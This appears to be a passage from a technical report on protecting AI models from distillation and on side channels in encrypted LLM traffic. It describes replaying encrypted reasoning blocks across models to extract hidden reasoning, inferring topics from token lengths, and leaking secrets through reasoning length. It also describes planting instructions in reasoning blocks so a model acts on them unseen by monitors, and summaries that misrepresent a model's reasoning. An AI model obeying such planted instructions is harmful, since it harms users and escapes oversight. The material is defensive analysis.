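Suppose the assumed budget is 1,000 queries and an attacker splits them into eight sessions of 125. Even if every question is long and contains the suspicious words, the score never exceeds 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.125 = 0.5875, so no decoys appear. Dai and Dong acknowledge that splitting sessions delays the defence. A provider could add up the scores of related accounts, but it would first have to identify those accounts.

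### Anthropic's October 2026 measures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic focused on protecting Claude's reasoning traces.

*Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek, describes some of the measures, which restrict how reasoning traces move between accounts and models. API accounts created since 31 August can't change certain parts of the earlier conversation when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older models, which have weaker safeguards, can no longer read traces written by newer ones. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the resulting trace, so a network can't collect a trace through one customer's account and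 extract its contents through another's.

Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to block requests that try to make Claude reveal its reasoning. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives the classifier's false positive rate as less than 0.1%. Anthropic considers the system about as robust as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

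Anthropic measured the 90 to 99% reduction itself, and KultureGeek notes that the figure does not come from an independent audit. The Straits Times quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of *reasoning tokens* extracted is now 10 to 100 times lower, so the figure doesn't count visible answers or attackers. The attack on GPT-5.4 mini didn't need a real reasoning trace from the model. If distillers switched to that method, Anthropic's figure would improve even though the copying continued.

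Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose distillers used to take 1 billion reasoning tokens a month, all of which Anthropic noticed, and it now sees them take 50 million. The measured reduction is 95%, but if they also take 200 million tokens unnoticed, the real reduction is 75%. Distillers may also have moved to other providers, which would help Anthropic without reducing extraction overall.

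The announcement also accused Z.ai of trying to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

### How many alarms are correct

A false positive rate of 0.1% can still mean that most alarms are wrong, because extraction requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in every million are attempts at extraction, and a classifier detects 95% of them. It raises 95 correct alarms. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 honest requests, which adds about 1,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

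95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

If 10,000 requests in a million were extraction attempts, about 91% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. If about 1,050 were, half of the alarms would be correct.

Two-stage systems make such low false positive rates practical. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes an earlier use of this design against attempts to get dangerous information from Claude. The first classifier uses little compute and checks everything. The second is more accurate but uses more compute, and it examines only what the first flags. If the first flags 5% of honest requests and the second wrongly confirms 2% of those, the overall false positive rate is 0.1%, and the second has to run on only about a twentieth of the traffic. However, missed attacks also add up across the stages. If the stages catch 98% and 97% of the attacks that reach them, together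 they catch about 95%.

The meaning of a false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per request, conversation or account. If it is per request and the errors are independent, an honest account that sends 670 requests has a 49% chance of at least one false alarm. A provider that banned accounts after one alarm would ban about half of such customers. If it waited for five alarms, it would ban only about 1 in 1,500 of them. An attacker who sent the same number of requests, 5% of them extraction attempts, would set off about 32 alarms.

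Counting alarms over many requests, or over a group of accounts, therefore gives much stronger evidence than a single alarm. But false alarms are rarely independent. A teacher who keeps asking for worked explanations may set off the same false alarm every day, so a person should review repeated alarms before the provider bans an established customer.

### Verification, caps, bans and altered answers

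A single alarm justifies at most a mild response that an honest customer can usually recover from, such as blocking one request or checking the customer's identity. In February 2026 Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most often.

A temporary usage cap is a reasonable next step when several signals all suggest extraction. It limits the loss while the provider investigates and leaves an honest customer with some access. According to The Tribune, Anthropic now uses caps, bans and charges for blocked queries against persistent abusers.

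Bans need stronger evidence because they can interrupt a customer's business. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected to distillation campaigns. Some bans came less than two hours after an operation began, according to KultureGeek. Bans that fast can disrupt a campaign that needs millions of answers, but they would probably come too late to stop one that needs only 10,000.

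Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers, to make probing the filters for gaps expensive. If the charge covers only the question at Opus 5.5's usual input price, a million blocked questions of 200 tokens would cost $800. That is a small sum for an AI company, though an honest customer might resent paying for a refusal. Anthropic says its stricter approach has also meant turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

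Subtly altering answers, which NSA, CISA and FBI recommend for suspected distillers, is the riskiest response. In the example where 9% of alarms are correct, a provider that altered every flagged answer would send ten of every eleven altered answers to honest customers. A customer who gets a refusal can complain or go elsewhere, but one who gets a slightly wrong answer may act on it. The distillers are better prepared, since the agencies report that the accused companies try to detect such countermeasures by checking the quality of the answers they collect.

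## Encrypted connections and what their traffic reveals

Encrypting the connection protects honest customers from an eavesdropper on the network, but it does nothing to stop fraudulent accounts. Encryption hides the words of a conversation much better than their length and timing.

### What TLS 1.3 provides

Inference interfaces normally use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind web addresses that start with "https". Version 1.3 sets up a connection like this:

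1. The client sends a list of encryption methods it supports and a temporary public key.
2. The server replies with a temporary public key of its own. Each side combines the other's public key with its own private one, and both arrive at the same secret. An observer who sees only the public keys can't compute it.
3. The server sends a certificate, which ties its name to a long-term public key, and signs the exchange so far with the matching private key. The client checks the signature and checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate.
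4. Both sides derive keys from the shared secret and use authenticated encryption for everything that follows.

The third step stops an impostor from posing as the provider. Authenticated encryption keeps the traffic confidential and exposes any tampering. Because both sides discard the temporary keys, someone who records the traffic and later steals the server's long-term key still can't decrypt the recording.

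TLS 1.3 also has a shortcut that lets a returning client send data in its first message. An attacker who records that message may be able to send it again, so a provider should not accept billable requests this way.

### Credentials tied to a key

In most connections only the server proves its identity during the handshake. The client then identifies itself with an API key or access token, a secret string that it includes in each request. Anyone who finds the string, perhaps in code that a developer published by mistake, can query the model at the owner's expense.

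A client certificate makes a stolen access token less useful. The client signs the handshake with a private key that never crosses the network, and the server refuses clients that can't do this. The provider can also put a fingerprint of the certificate in the token, so that the token works only on connections made with that certificate.

Clients that can't easily use certificates can instead sign each request using a standard called DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession). The signed statement includes the request's address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The server checks that the signature matches the key named in the token and can reject a request if it has already seen its number.

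Both methods stop a thief who has only the token. Malware on the customer's computer may still be able to use the private key, even if special hardware prevents copying it. Neither method stops a distiller who opens an account and holds its keys legitimately, or a customer who willingly forwards other people's requests.

### Reading the lengths of tokens

The encryption methods in TLS 1.3 add a fixed number of bytes to each message, so

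size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant

The protocol lets the sender add padding to hide the size but doesn't require it. This matters for language models because most interfaces stream answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it.

Suppose a model writes "I need more details about your rash." and each packet has 100 bytes of overhead. The eight packets are 101, 105, 105, 108, 106, 105, 105 and 101 bytes long. Subtracting 100 gives the length of each token, including the space before a word. A token of length 1 is almost always punctuation, which helps an eavesdropper find the ends of sentences.

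In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained language models to turn such sequences back into text. One model predicted the first segment of a reply, roughly a sentence, and a second predicted each later segment, using the previous prediction as context. The researchers trained both on GPT-4's replies, which an attacker can collect as an ordinary customer, and tested them on 10,000 other replies.

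| Result | First segment | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.5, counted as finding the topic | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| Similarity above 0.9 | 28.9% | 5.5% |
| Every character correct | 13.8% | 0.3% |

The paper's figures of 29% of responses reconstructed and 55% of topics inferred therefore apply to first segments, which are the easiest part because assistants tend to open with stock phrases. The threshold for counting a topic as inferred is also lenient. One reconstruction counted as a success replaced "liver function" with "sleep patterns" in describing alcohol's harmful effects, which would mislead anyone trying to learn about the user's health.

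The attack's success rate on first segments from real network traffic ranged from 18% for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs, to 53% for the company's marketplace of custom assistants. An attack model trained on general web text succeeded only 5% of the time in the main test, so the attack depended on examples of the target's style.

### Inferring the topic with Whisper Leak

An eavesdropper may only want to know who is asking about a forbidden subject. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether encrypted traffic reveals this for 28 hosted models. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each version 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers to identify the target topic from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets, holding out 20 of the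 100 versions for testing.

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. The researchers summarised both with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier. The best attack scored between 71.2% on Amazon's Nova Lite and 100.0% on Mistral Large. McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 models exceeded 98%, but their table shows 12 above that level and one at 98.0%. Seventeen models scored at least 97%.

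Nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering, a far higher share than in normal traffic. The researchers therefore projected the results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at 20% recall, meaning the eavesdropper would find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering without a false alarm.

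This projection rests on very little data. The figures in the table are consistent with a test set of about 2,340 unrelated questions. A single false alarm among them would correspond to about 4.3 per 10,000, compared with an average of 0.2 correct detections at 20% recall. Precision would then be about 4.5%, not 100%. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, and Microsoft's blog post on the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also describes the precision figures as projections. The experiment provides strong evidence that topics leak, but it only weakly supports the claim that someone could search a whole country's traffic for a rare topic.

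An eavesdropper who watches one person for months has an easier task, because they can combine evidence from many conversations. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* found no indication that anyone had used the attack in practice.

### Padding, batching and filler

McDonald and Bar Or told providers about the attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. Streamed responses from OpenAI and Microsoft include a field called "obfuscation", which contains random text of varying length. Mistral's "p" field has a similar effect. Cloudflare had already added random padding after Weiss and colleagues' work.

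The researchers measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose for the summary because it was both vulnerable and hard to protect:

| Defence | Provider | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-length filler | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra bandwidth, not measured |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Some delay, not measured |
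| Fake packets at random times | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Random filler hides individual tokens better than whole answers. Suppose each token gets between 0 and 15 bytes of filler, with every length equally likely. That is enough to disguise a five-letter word, but over 400 tokens the variations largely cancel out. An eavesdropper who subtracts the average filler can estimate the answer's length with a typical error of about 92 bytes, or about 5% for an 1,800-character answer. Filler also leaves the timing unchanged.

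Batching also removes some of the timing information. At 50 tokens a second, the first token in a group of five waits an extra 80 milliseconds, which few users would notice. Groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. But some services that already grouped their tokens still leaked information, including Alibaba's Qwen models at about 4.4 tokens per message.

Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure, its cloud service, no longer practical. The main experiment offers some support for this judgement, although a score of 92.9% seems high. In that experiment, the same model scored 93.4% without filler, but the projected precision at 10% recall was only 2.3%, so an eavesdropper looking for a rare topic would face mostly false alarms. The judgement is less convincing for a person under long-term surveillance.

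Providers can hide more by padding every packet to the same size and sending packets at fixed intervals, whether or not new tokens are ready. An observer then learns little beyond roughly how long the answer took. This uses more bandwidth, but a thousand 256-byte packets add up to only about a quarter of a megabyte. Turning streaming off also hides the token pattern, but at 50 tokens a second, a user would wait 20 seconds for the first word of a 1,000-token answer.

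None of these fixes makes extraction harder, because the client's software discards the filler, reassembles the batches and has the same text to train on.

### Where the padding stops

A provider's padding may not reach the end user. If a medical start-up builds a chatbot on another company's API, the start-up's server receives the padded messages, removes the padding and streams the answer to the patient over a second connection. Unless the start-up adds its own padding, an eavesdropper on that connection sees the original token lengths.

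In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a model and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. They then tried to identify which of ten topics a conversation was about, using separate sets of medical and legal questions. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Service | Medical | Legal |
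|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| Independent chatbot built on a GPT model | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o's API | 73.0% | 80.7% |

The researchers also report recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation. Their attacker had already collected thousands of similar exchanges from the same application, and the medical prompts followed a set structure, with a list of diseases to choose from. Open-ended conversations would probably be harder to recover.

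A larger study, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), reached similar conclusions from 60,000 recorded exchanges with ten open models. The researchers identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. Using only the traffic from the replies, they also assigned unseen prompts to the correct one of six categories, such as programming or summarising, 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

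Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded groups of AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task. Using all the traffic features, they identified the type of task, out of ten, about 86% of the time. Without packet or message sizes, accuracy was still 54% to 59%, because different tasks produced different patterns of calls and pauses. Padding alone would therefore not hide what the agents were doing. But the researchers ran the models on their own hardware, captured the agents' traffic inside the machine and didn't test padding. Their attacker also knew all the possible answers in advance, unlike an eavesdropper on a public network.

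### Shared caches and speculative decoding

When customers share a prompt cache, an attacker can guess how another customer's prompt begins and test the guess by timing the reply, without seeing the victim's traffic. A fast reply suggests the guess is right, so the attacker can extend it and try again. Some services also reuse results for prompts with similar meanings, which can reveal a prompt's subject without its exact wording.

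The simplest defence is to give each customer a separate cache, though the server then repeats work that customers could have shared. Another option is to keep the shared cache and delay fast replies, but delaying only the first token doesn't work. Suppose a cached reply starts after 0.2 seconds and an uncached one after 0.8. If the server holds the first token for 0.6 seconds while the model generates 50 tokens a second, about 30 more tokens will be waiting when the first is released. They then arrive in a burst, which reveals that the reply was cached.

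*Mirage* (2026) describes a system that delays the whole stream by the same amount, which preserves the normal gaps between tokens. If t is the actual time to the first token and τ is a target based on uncached requests, the user sees the first token after

max(t, τ)

The system sets its delays using the 97th percentile of uncached response times, not the average. This makes users wait longer, but versions with shorter delays left timing differences that an attacker could exploit. Caching still saves the provider computation, but customers lose the faster replies it normally gives them.

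Speculative decoding creates a different timing pattern. A fast method proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them together and keeps those before the first mistake. Predictable text therefore arrives in larger groups than surprising text. A study quoted in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, used these patterns to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. Accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 100% across four versions of the technique. When the model's output was more random, accuracy on one version fell to 24%, compared with the 2% expected from guessing.

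Hiding packet sizes doesn't remove this signal. On a server with speculative decoding, Zhang, Wu and colleagues identified 77.7% of medical topics just from the number of tokens in each group. The same method did no better than chance on GPT-4o's API, so the leak depends on how the provider runs the model. Sending a fixed number of tokens at fixed intervals would hide the groups but lose some of the speed gained from speculative decoding.

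### A secret in the length of hidden reasoning

A client can also create a side channel deliberately by making the model think for longer or shorter depending on the value of a secret. In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green described such an experiment in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. He put a secret byte in an application's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. Then, acting as a malicious user, he asked the model to do a simple calculation if a particular bit was 0 and a long checksum if it was 1. The visible answer was the same in both cases.

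The model did the calculation in its hidden reasoning, which the API returned in encrypted form. Green couldn't read the reasoning, but he could see how long it was. Ten trials for each of the eight bits, 80 in all, were enough to read the byte. Response times gave a similar signal, so the attack might also work through a chat window that doesn't expose the encrypted block. (Green also managed to replay these blocks in other sessions, which is a separate weakness.)

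At ten trials per bit, reading a secret of 100 one-byte characters would take 8,000 requests, or a little over two hours at 60 a minute. A rate limit would therefore have to be very strict to protect a short password. Green also tried to read the providers' own system prompts through the APIs but found none to extract, and did not test the public chatbots. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an attacker can read those prompts.

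OpenAI told Green that it could not reproduce his report, though he sent his scripts too late to settle the matter. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning for developers. Better encryption wouldn't help, because the leak comes from the amount of reasoning. Padding the encrypted block would hide its size, but the token count on the bill and the response time would still reveal the secret. Green suggests models may have to refuse such requests before reasoning about them, although deciding whether to refuse often takes reasoning too. A simpler option for application developers is to keep passwords and other secrets out of the model's instructions.

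## Encrypted reasoning returned to the client

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide their models' reasoning from API clients but send them an encrypted copy. The client can't read the copy, only store it and send it back with the next request.

Many interfaces return encrypted reasoning to the client because they keep no record of a conversation between requests, so the client has to resend the whole conversation each time. Suppose a travel company's software uses a model to book a flight. The model works out which dates and airports to check, returns a price lookup for the software to run, and stops. The software then sends the prices in a new request. Unless that request also includes the earlier reasoning, the model has to work out the plan again.

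Giving the client an encrypted copy of the reasoning keeps the text from competitors who want it for distillation. The provider then doesn't have to store the reasoning for every open conversation, and the method also works for customers who choose a mode in which the provider retains no data.

Green measured the length of these blocks and also tried altering them for *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* in May 2026. Any change to the encrypted text produced an error, which suggests authenticated encryption. Anthropic calls its block a "signature", but Green found no digital signature in it.

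### What authenticated encryption can check

To make a block, the server computes

(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, M, A)

K is the provider's secret key, N is a nonce (a number the server uses only once), and M is the reasoning. The results are the encrypted text C and a short tag T. A is the associated data, which the function doesn't encrypt but does use to compute the tag. When the block comes back, the server computes

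Decrypt(K, N, C, A, T)

This returns M if every input is the same as before, and an error if any of them differs.

Associated data can bind a block to its context. Suppose the associated data is "account 17, conversation 42, model P". If account 18 sends the block, the server fills in "account 18" from the login details, and decryption fails. The server has to take the account, conversation and model from the new request. If it reads them from a label attached to the block, a thief can copy the label too, and the check succeeds. The tag then proves only that the provider made the block and nobody has changed it. Panfilov and colleagues concluded that providers had authenticated the content of each block but not the context in which a client used it.

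The nonce doesn't have to be secret, but reusing one with the same key is dangerous. In the ciphers Green suspects Anthropic uses, two messages encrypted with the same key and nonce get the same random-looking mask, so anyone with both ciphertexts can cancel it out and learn how the messages differ. Green thought Anthropic's 12-byte nonces were probably a bit short. If a provider chose them at random and encrypted a trillion blocks with one key, the chance of at least one repeat would be about 1 in 160,000. Using a separate key for each customer would make repeats under the same key much rarer.

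### Replay across sessions, accounts and models

Green couldn't alter a block, but he could send an old one back unchanged. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted blocks out of order, in other sessions and in other accounts. OpenAI also accepted them across models, while Anthropic was more restrictive. He inferred that each company probably used a single key for all its customers. If so, that key would also protect the reasoning of customers who had asked for no data retention.

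A server may accept a block without the model using it, so Green tested whether the model did. He had a model reason about a social security number in one session, then replayed the block in a session on another account. The number appeared in the new answer, although nobody had mentioned it in that session. But when he had told the original model to keep something secret, the models mostly did not reveal it after a replay either. He had found a design flaw but no practical way to exploit it. He reported the flaw and the length leak to both companies and advised them to prevent replay.

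Panfilov and colleagues turned the flaw into a working attack in early July 2026. Providers train their most capable models to refuse requests to reveal hidden reasoning, but their cheaper models often have weaker safeguards. Because encrypted blocks worked across models, an attacker could send a block from one of the most capable models to a cheaper one and have it repeat the reasoning in a visible answer. The attacker didn't need the key because the provider's server decrypted the block.

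The researchers tested six models from each company. All of Google's models accepted one another's blocks. Anthropic's did too, except that only Fable 5 accepted blocks from Fable 5. Anthropic apparently already had a way to restrict blocks by model. At OpenAI, the three GPT-5.6 models accepted one another's blocks and those of older models, while the older models accepted only their own.

Panfilov and colleagues had no original reasoning to compare with the recovered text, so they checked its length against the number of reasoning tokens billed. They report a median ratio of 1.00 for all three providers over 120 programming problems per model, with between 82% and 89% of the traces within 5% of the billed length. A model inventing the text would be unlikely to match the length so often, though a match doesn't prove that every word is right. The recovered text was also about five times as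 long as the summaries that clients normally receive.

Recovering 10,000 traces of 12,000 tokens each would have cost about $720, not counting the queries that produced them. Monitoring the flagship model for suspicious prompts would not have helped much, because the attacker could ask it ordinary questions and send the revealing requests to the cheaper model.

### Secrets in published transcripts

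Portable blocks also put honest users at risk. Developers publish transcripts of AI agents' work so that others can study or reproduce it, and these transcripts often include the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained a sensitive item, but sessions averaged 47 blocks each, so 4.9% of sessions had at least one such block.

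Some of the transcripts came from benchmarks that give agents invented identities. In the genuine user sessions, the researchers found 704 sensitive items, including 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 7 private keys, 30 personal email addresses and 36 postal addresses. A language model labelled the items, and the researchers then deleted the secrets, so outsiders can't easily check the count.

Of the 704 items in the encrypted blocks, 640 also appeared in the visible conversation, where anyone could read them without an attack. The other 64 are more worrying because a careful user could not have found them. The model may have taken them from its memory of earlier conversations, or the user may have deleted them from the visible text before publishing it. Requests to clean up a session were a common cause, since the model's hidden reasoning would list the passwords and names to remove.

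Users can't search encrypted blocks for secrets, so the only safe way to share a transcript that contains them is to delete the blocks first. For sessions already online, Panfilov and colleagues advise treating everything the model reasoned about as potentially disclosed, which in practice means replacing any password or key the agent handled.

Attackers could also use portable blocks to plant instructions. In one demonstration, a user asked for a script to edit a slide presentation, and the model wrote one that also uploaded the file to an attacker's server. The instruction to upload it was in a block the researchers had added to the conversation, and the model treated it as its own earlier reasoning. A monitor that read only the visible conversation would have missed the instruction. In another test, an agent resumed a long research task from a poisoned transcript and uploaded its notes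 after every change. These examples show that the attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked.

The attacks had stopped working at all three companies by the time the paper came out in August. Panfilov and colleagues say the providers mostly fixed the flaw with stricter checks, such as hashing session details into each block so that it works only in its own conversation and with the model that made it.

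### The campaign OpenAI found

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes other people's attempts to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models, which began in the first week of July. One method was to copy an encrypted block from one conversation and ask a model in another conversation to write out the block's contents.

OpenAI counted 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. Users averaged fewer than four requests each over the two days, so no practical per-account rate limit would have stopped the requests. OpenAI then linked the pattern to a cluster of more than 15,000 users and shut the operation down by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

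OpenAI stressed that the operators "did not break our encryption" or get into a database of stored conversations. This is probably true but offers little reassurance, because an attacker who can get the provider's server to decrypt a block doesn't need to break the cipher. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many of the requests succeeded or which models they targeted.

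OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI. It published no evidence for this and told reporters that it was withholding further information for security reasons, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). Anthropic had made a similar accusation earlier that month, claiming that Moonshot saved encrypted reasoning from Claude and had Claude turn it back into readable text in new sessions, according to Tom's Hardware. The accusation is more credible because two companies described the same technique, but both compete with Moonshot. In July, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

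Panfilov and colleagues looked for independent evidence in Kimi K3 itself. They started its reasoning with the first 1% of a trace recovered from Claude Opus 4.8 and let it write the rest, including the visible answer. On 29 of 30 exam questions, this made Kimi K3's answers share more words and phrases with Claude's. Another open model, Inkling, showed no significant change. The result is consistent with training on Claude's reasoning, but the researchers say it can't establish distillation. The sample was small, and Kimi K3 might also have learned Claude's style from public web text.

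### What each repair costs

The possible repairs stop different kinds of misuse, and most of them make the interface less convenient.

| Repair | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bind each block to an account | Other people decoding a leaked or published block | Colleagues with separate accounts can't continue each other's sessions |
| Bind it to a conversation | Moving a single block into a different conversation | Editing, branching and shortening conversations become harder |
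| Bind it to a model | A weaker model reading a stronger one's reasoning | Switching models loses the earlier reasoning |
| Store reasoning on the server and send a random identifier | Clients collecting or publishing the encrypted text | Storage, a more complex interface and retained customer data |
| Retire old keys | Decoding blocks that are already public | Paused sessions lose their reasoning |
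| Discard reasoning after each turn | Later requests recovering it | The model may have to repeat work |

The easiest fix is to bind each encrypted block to an account. The server adds the account number to the associated data and compares it with the caller's, without storing anything. This would have protected the secrets in published transcripts from strangers, but it doesn't stop a distiller from decoding blocks from their own account.

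Binding to a conversation is harder because honest users change their conversations. They go back and try a different question, or their software deletes old messages to save space. Panfilov and colleagues suggest linking each block to the one before it. If τₙ is the reasoning in block n, the associated data of the next block includes

H(user ‖ session ‖ H(τₙ ‖ s₂) ‖ s₁)

where H is a hash function, ‖ joins pieces of text, and s₁ and s₂ are extra values called salts. An attacker who has only block 4 can't use it in a new conversation, because the server expects block 3 before it. But if an honest client deletes blocks 2 and 3 to shorten the conversation, the server can't check block 4 either.

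The researchers therefore recommend a weaker rule that checks only the order of the remaining blocks. The server would keep a short hash for each session, structured so that the server can still verify individual blocks after the client has deleted others. Storing the hash takes much less space than storing the reasoning itself, but the server is no longer entirely stateless. An attacker could still replay a whole conversation in its original order.

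They also propose that the server never accept the same block twice. Taken literally, this would break normal use, since clients resend earlier blocks with every new request. The server would need to remember which blocks it had seen and distinguish a continued conversation from a copied one.

OpenAI has adopted a strict form of context binding. If a user edits an earlier message, the conversation can continue, but the API drops the reasoning that came after that message, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Anthropic's October measures also restrict editing and the movement of traces between accounts and models.

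If the server stored the reasoning, the client would hold an identifier instead of the encrypted text. The disk space is probably affordable, since a provider handling 100 million requests a day, each with 10,000 tokens of reasoning, would store about 4 terabytes a day. A bigger obstacle is that some customers don't want the provider to keep their data. The server would also have to check which account and conversation an identifier came from, or attackers could replay identifiers as they replayed blocks.

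None of the binding schemes can protect blocks that are already public, because those blocks carry no record of their context. Only retiring the old key makes them permanently unreadable. To help customers with paused sessions, Panfilov and colleagues suggest accepting both formats for a limited time and issuing new blocks to users who can prove they own the old ones. The old blocks can still be replayed until that period ends. A provider can also revoke individual blocks, which would inconvenience few honest customers but requires the provider to notice suspicious use first.

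Discarding the reasoning after each answer is simpler than returning it encrypted, and several providers already support it. It suits separate questions better than long tasks, where the model would repeatedly have to reconstruct its earlier reasoning.

### A model can still repeat what it reads

Even with perfect binding, a user can try to persuade the model to reveal its earlier reasoning within the original conversation, because the model has to read that reasoning to continue from it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" at best. They recommend training models to refuse such requests, however harmless they look, but present this as future work.

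OpenAI's later tests show how much the protection of reasoning depends on the model's behaviour. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) reports that automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. A second test targeted the reasoning behind the current answer, where binding can't help because there is no old block to replay. The rate in that test fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news report that also says the test used six attacking models.

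This is a large improvement, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and human attackers may find methods that its automated ones did not. A low success rate also protects less if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.9% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts on the same problem have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. The provider still has to detect repeated attempts and act on them.

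Every route to the model also needs the same protection. OpenAI said in September that it still had to extend its safeguards to versions of its models hosted by partner companies. It also planned further checks for attempts to smuggle reasoning out through tools, the external programs a model can call. O'Shei reports that OpenAI now looks for such attempts by scanning the text its models send to tools.

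### The case for showing users the reasoning

Panfilov and colleagues also question whether providers should hide reasoning at all. If users could read it, they could remove passwords before publishing a transcript and might notice a planted instruction. More people could also watch for signs that a model was misbehaving, a job that falls mainly to the provider's staff when the reasoning is hidden.

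Summaries are a poor substitute for the full reasoning because they can misrepresent it. In one example, the summary of Opus 4.8's work on a competition geometry problem described an orderly solution using triangles and the law of cosines. In the recovered reasoning, the model recognised the problem and stated the correct answer before doing any calculation. A user who read only the summary would think the model had derived the answer, when it had probably remembered it.

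O'Shei makes the more practical argument that customers pay for the reasoning tokens, and that the reasoning often contains the earliest sign that an agent is going wrong. A company that can read it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes something important.

However, readable reasoning is a limited safeguard. Some of the recovered text, especially from OpenAI's models, was so compressed or garbled that a user might have learned little from it. Reasoning can also contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. When the researchers asked Opus 4.8 how carmakers could prevent theft, its answer was harmless, but its reasoning discussed the weaknesses that thieves exploit. Hiding the reasoning lets a model think about such a topic without giving the details to everyone who asks.

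The commercial benefit of hiding the reasoning is less certain than providers' efforts suggest. OKDIARIO describes an OpenAI study of programming and security tasks in which a student model trained on exact reasoning usually beat one trained on summaries at first. After further training, it stayed ahead only when both could use the largest amount of computation tested.

Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider ending encryption for older models, whose reasoning is less valuable to competitors. For newer models, they ask providers to at least tell users when hidden reasoning contains personal information. This warning wouldn't reveal the reasoning, but a developer who saw it would know to delete the encrypted blocks before publishing a transcript.

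## Private inference and its conflict with monitoring

Private inference lets a client use a model without showing the provider its question, the reverse of encrypted reasoning, which hides the provider's text from the client. A hospital could then ask about a patient's notes without trusting the company that runs the model. Homomorphic encryption keeps the question private by calculating on encrypted data, secure multi-party computation by splitting the calculation between parties, and confidential computing by running the model in isolated hardware. All three protect honest clients but make it harder for a provider to notice extraction.

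### Homomorphic encryption

The Paillier scheme, from 1999, shows the idea with small numbers. The client chooses two secret primes, 3 and 5, and publishes their product, 15. To encrypt a number m, it picks a random r and computes

c = (1 + 15m) × r¹⁵ mod 225

where "mod 225" means the remainder after dividing by 225 (15²). With r = 2, the number 2 becomes 158. With r = 4, the number 3 becomes 154. The server sees only these two ciphertexts. It multiplies them and gets 158 × 154 mod 225 = 32, which the client decrypts in three steps:

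1. 32⁴ mod 225 = 76
2. (76 − 1) / 15 = 5
3. 5 × 4 mod 15 = 5

The server has added 2 and 3 without seeing either number. It can't decrypt the result itself, because the 4s in the first and third steps come from the secret primes.

The server can also multiply a hidden number by a weight it knows, by raising the number's ciphertext to the power of the weight. For weights of 3 and 2, it computes 158³ × 154² mod 225 = 17, which decrypts to 12, or 3 × 2 + 2 × 3. A neuron computes the same kind of weighted sum before its non-linear step. Because 15 is easy to factor, real keys use primes with hundreds of digits.

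In 2016, researchers at Microsoft used a more capable scheme to recognise handwritten digits. Their system, CryptoNets, replaced the network's usual non-linear function with squaring, which takes only one multiplication. A run took about four minutes, whether it processed one image or 4,096.

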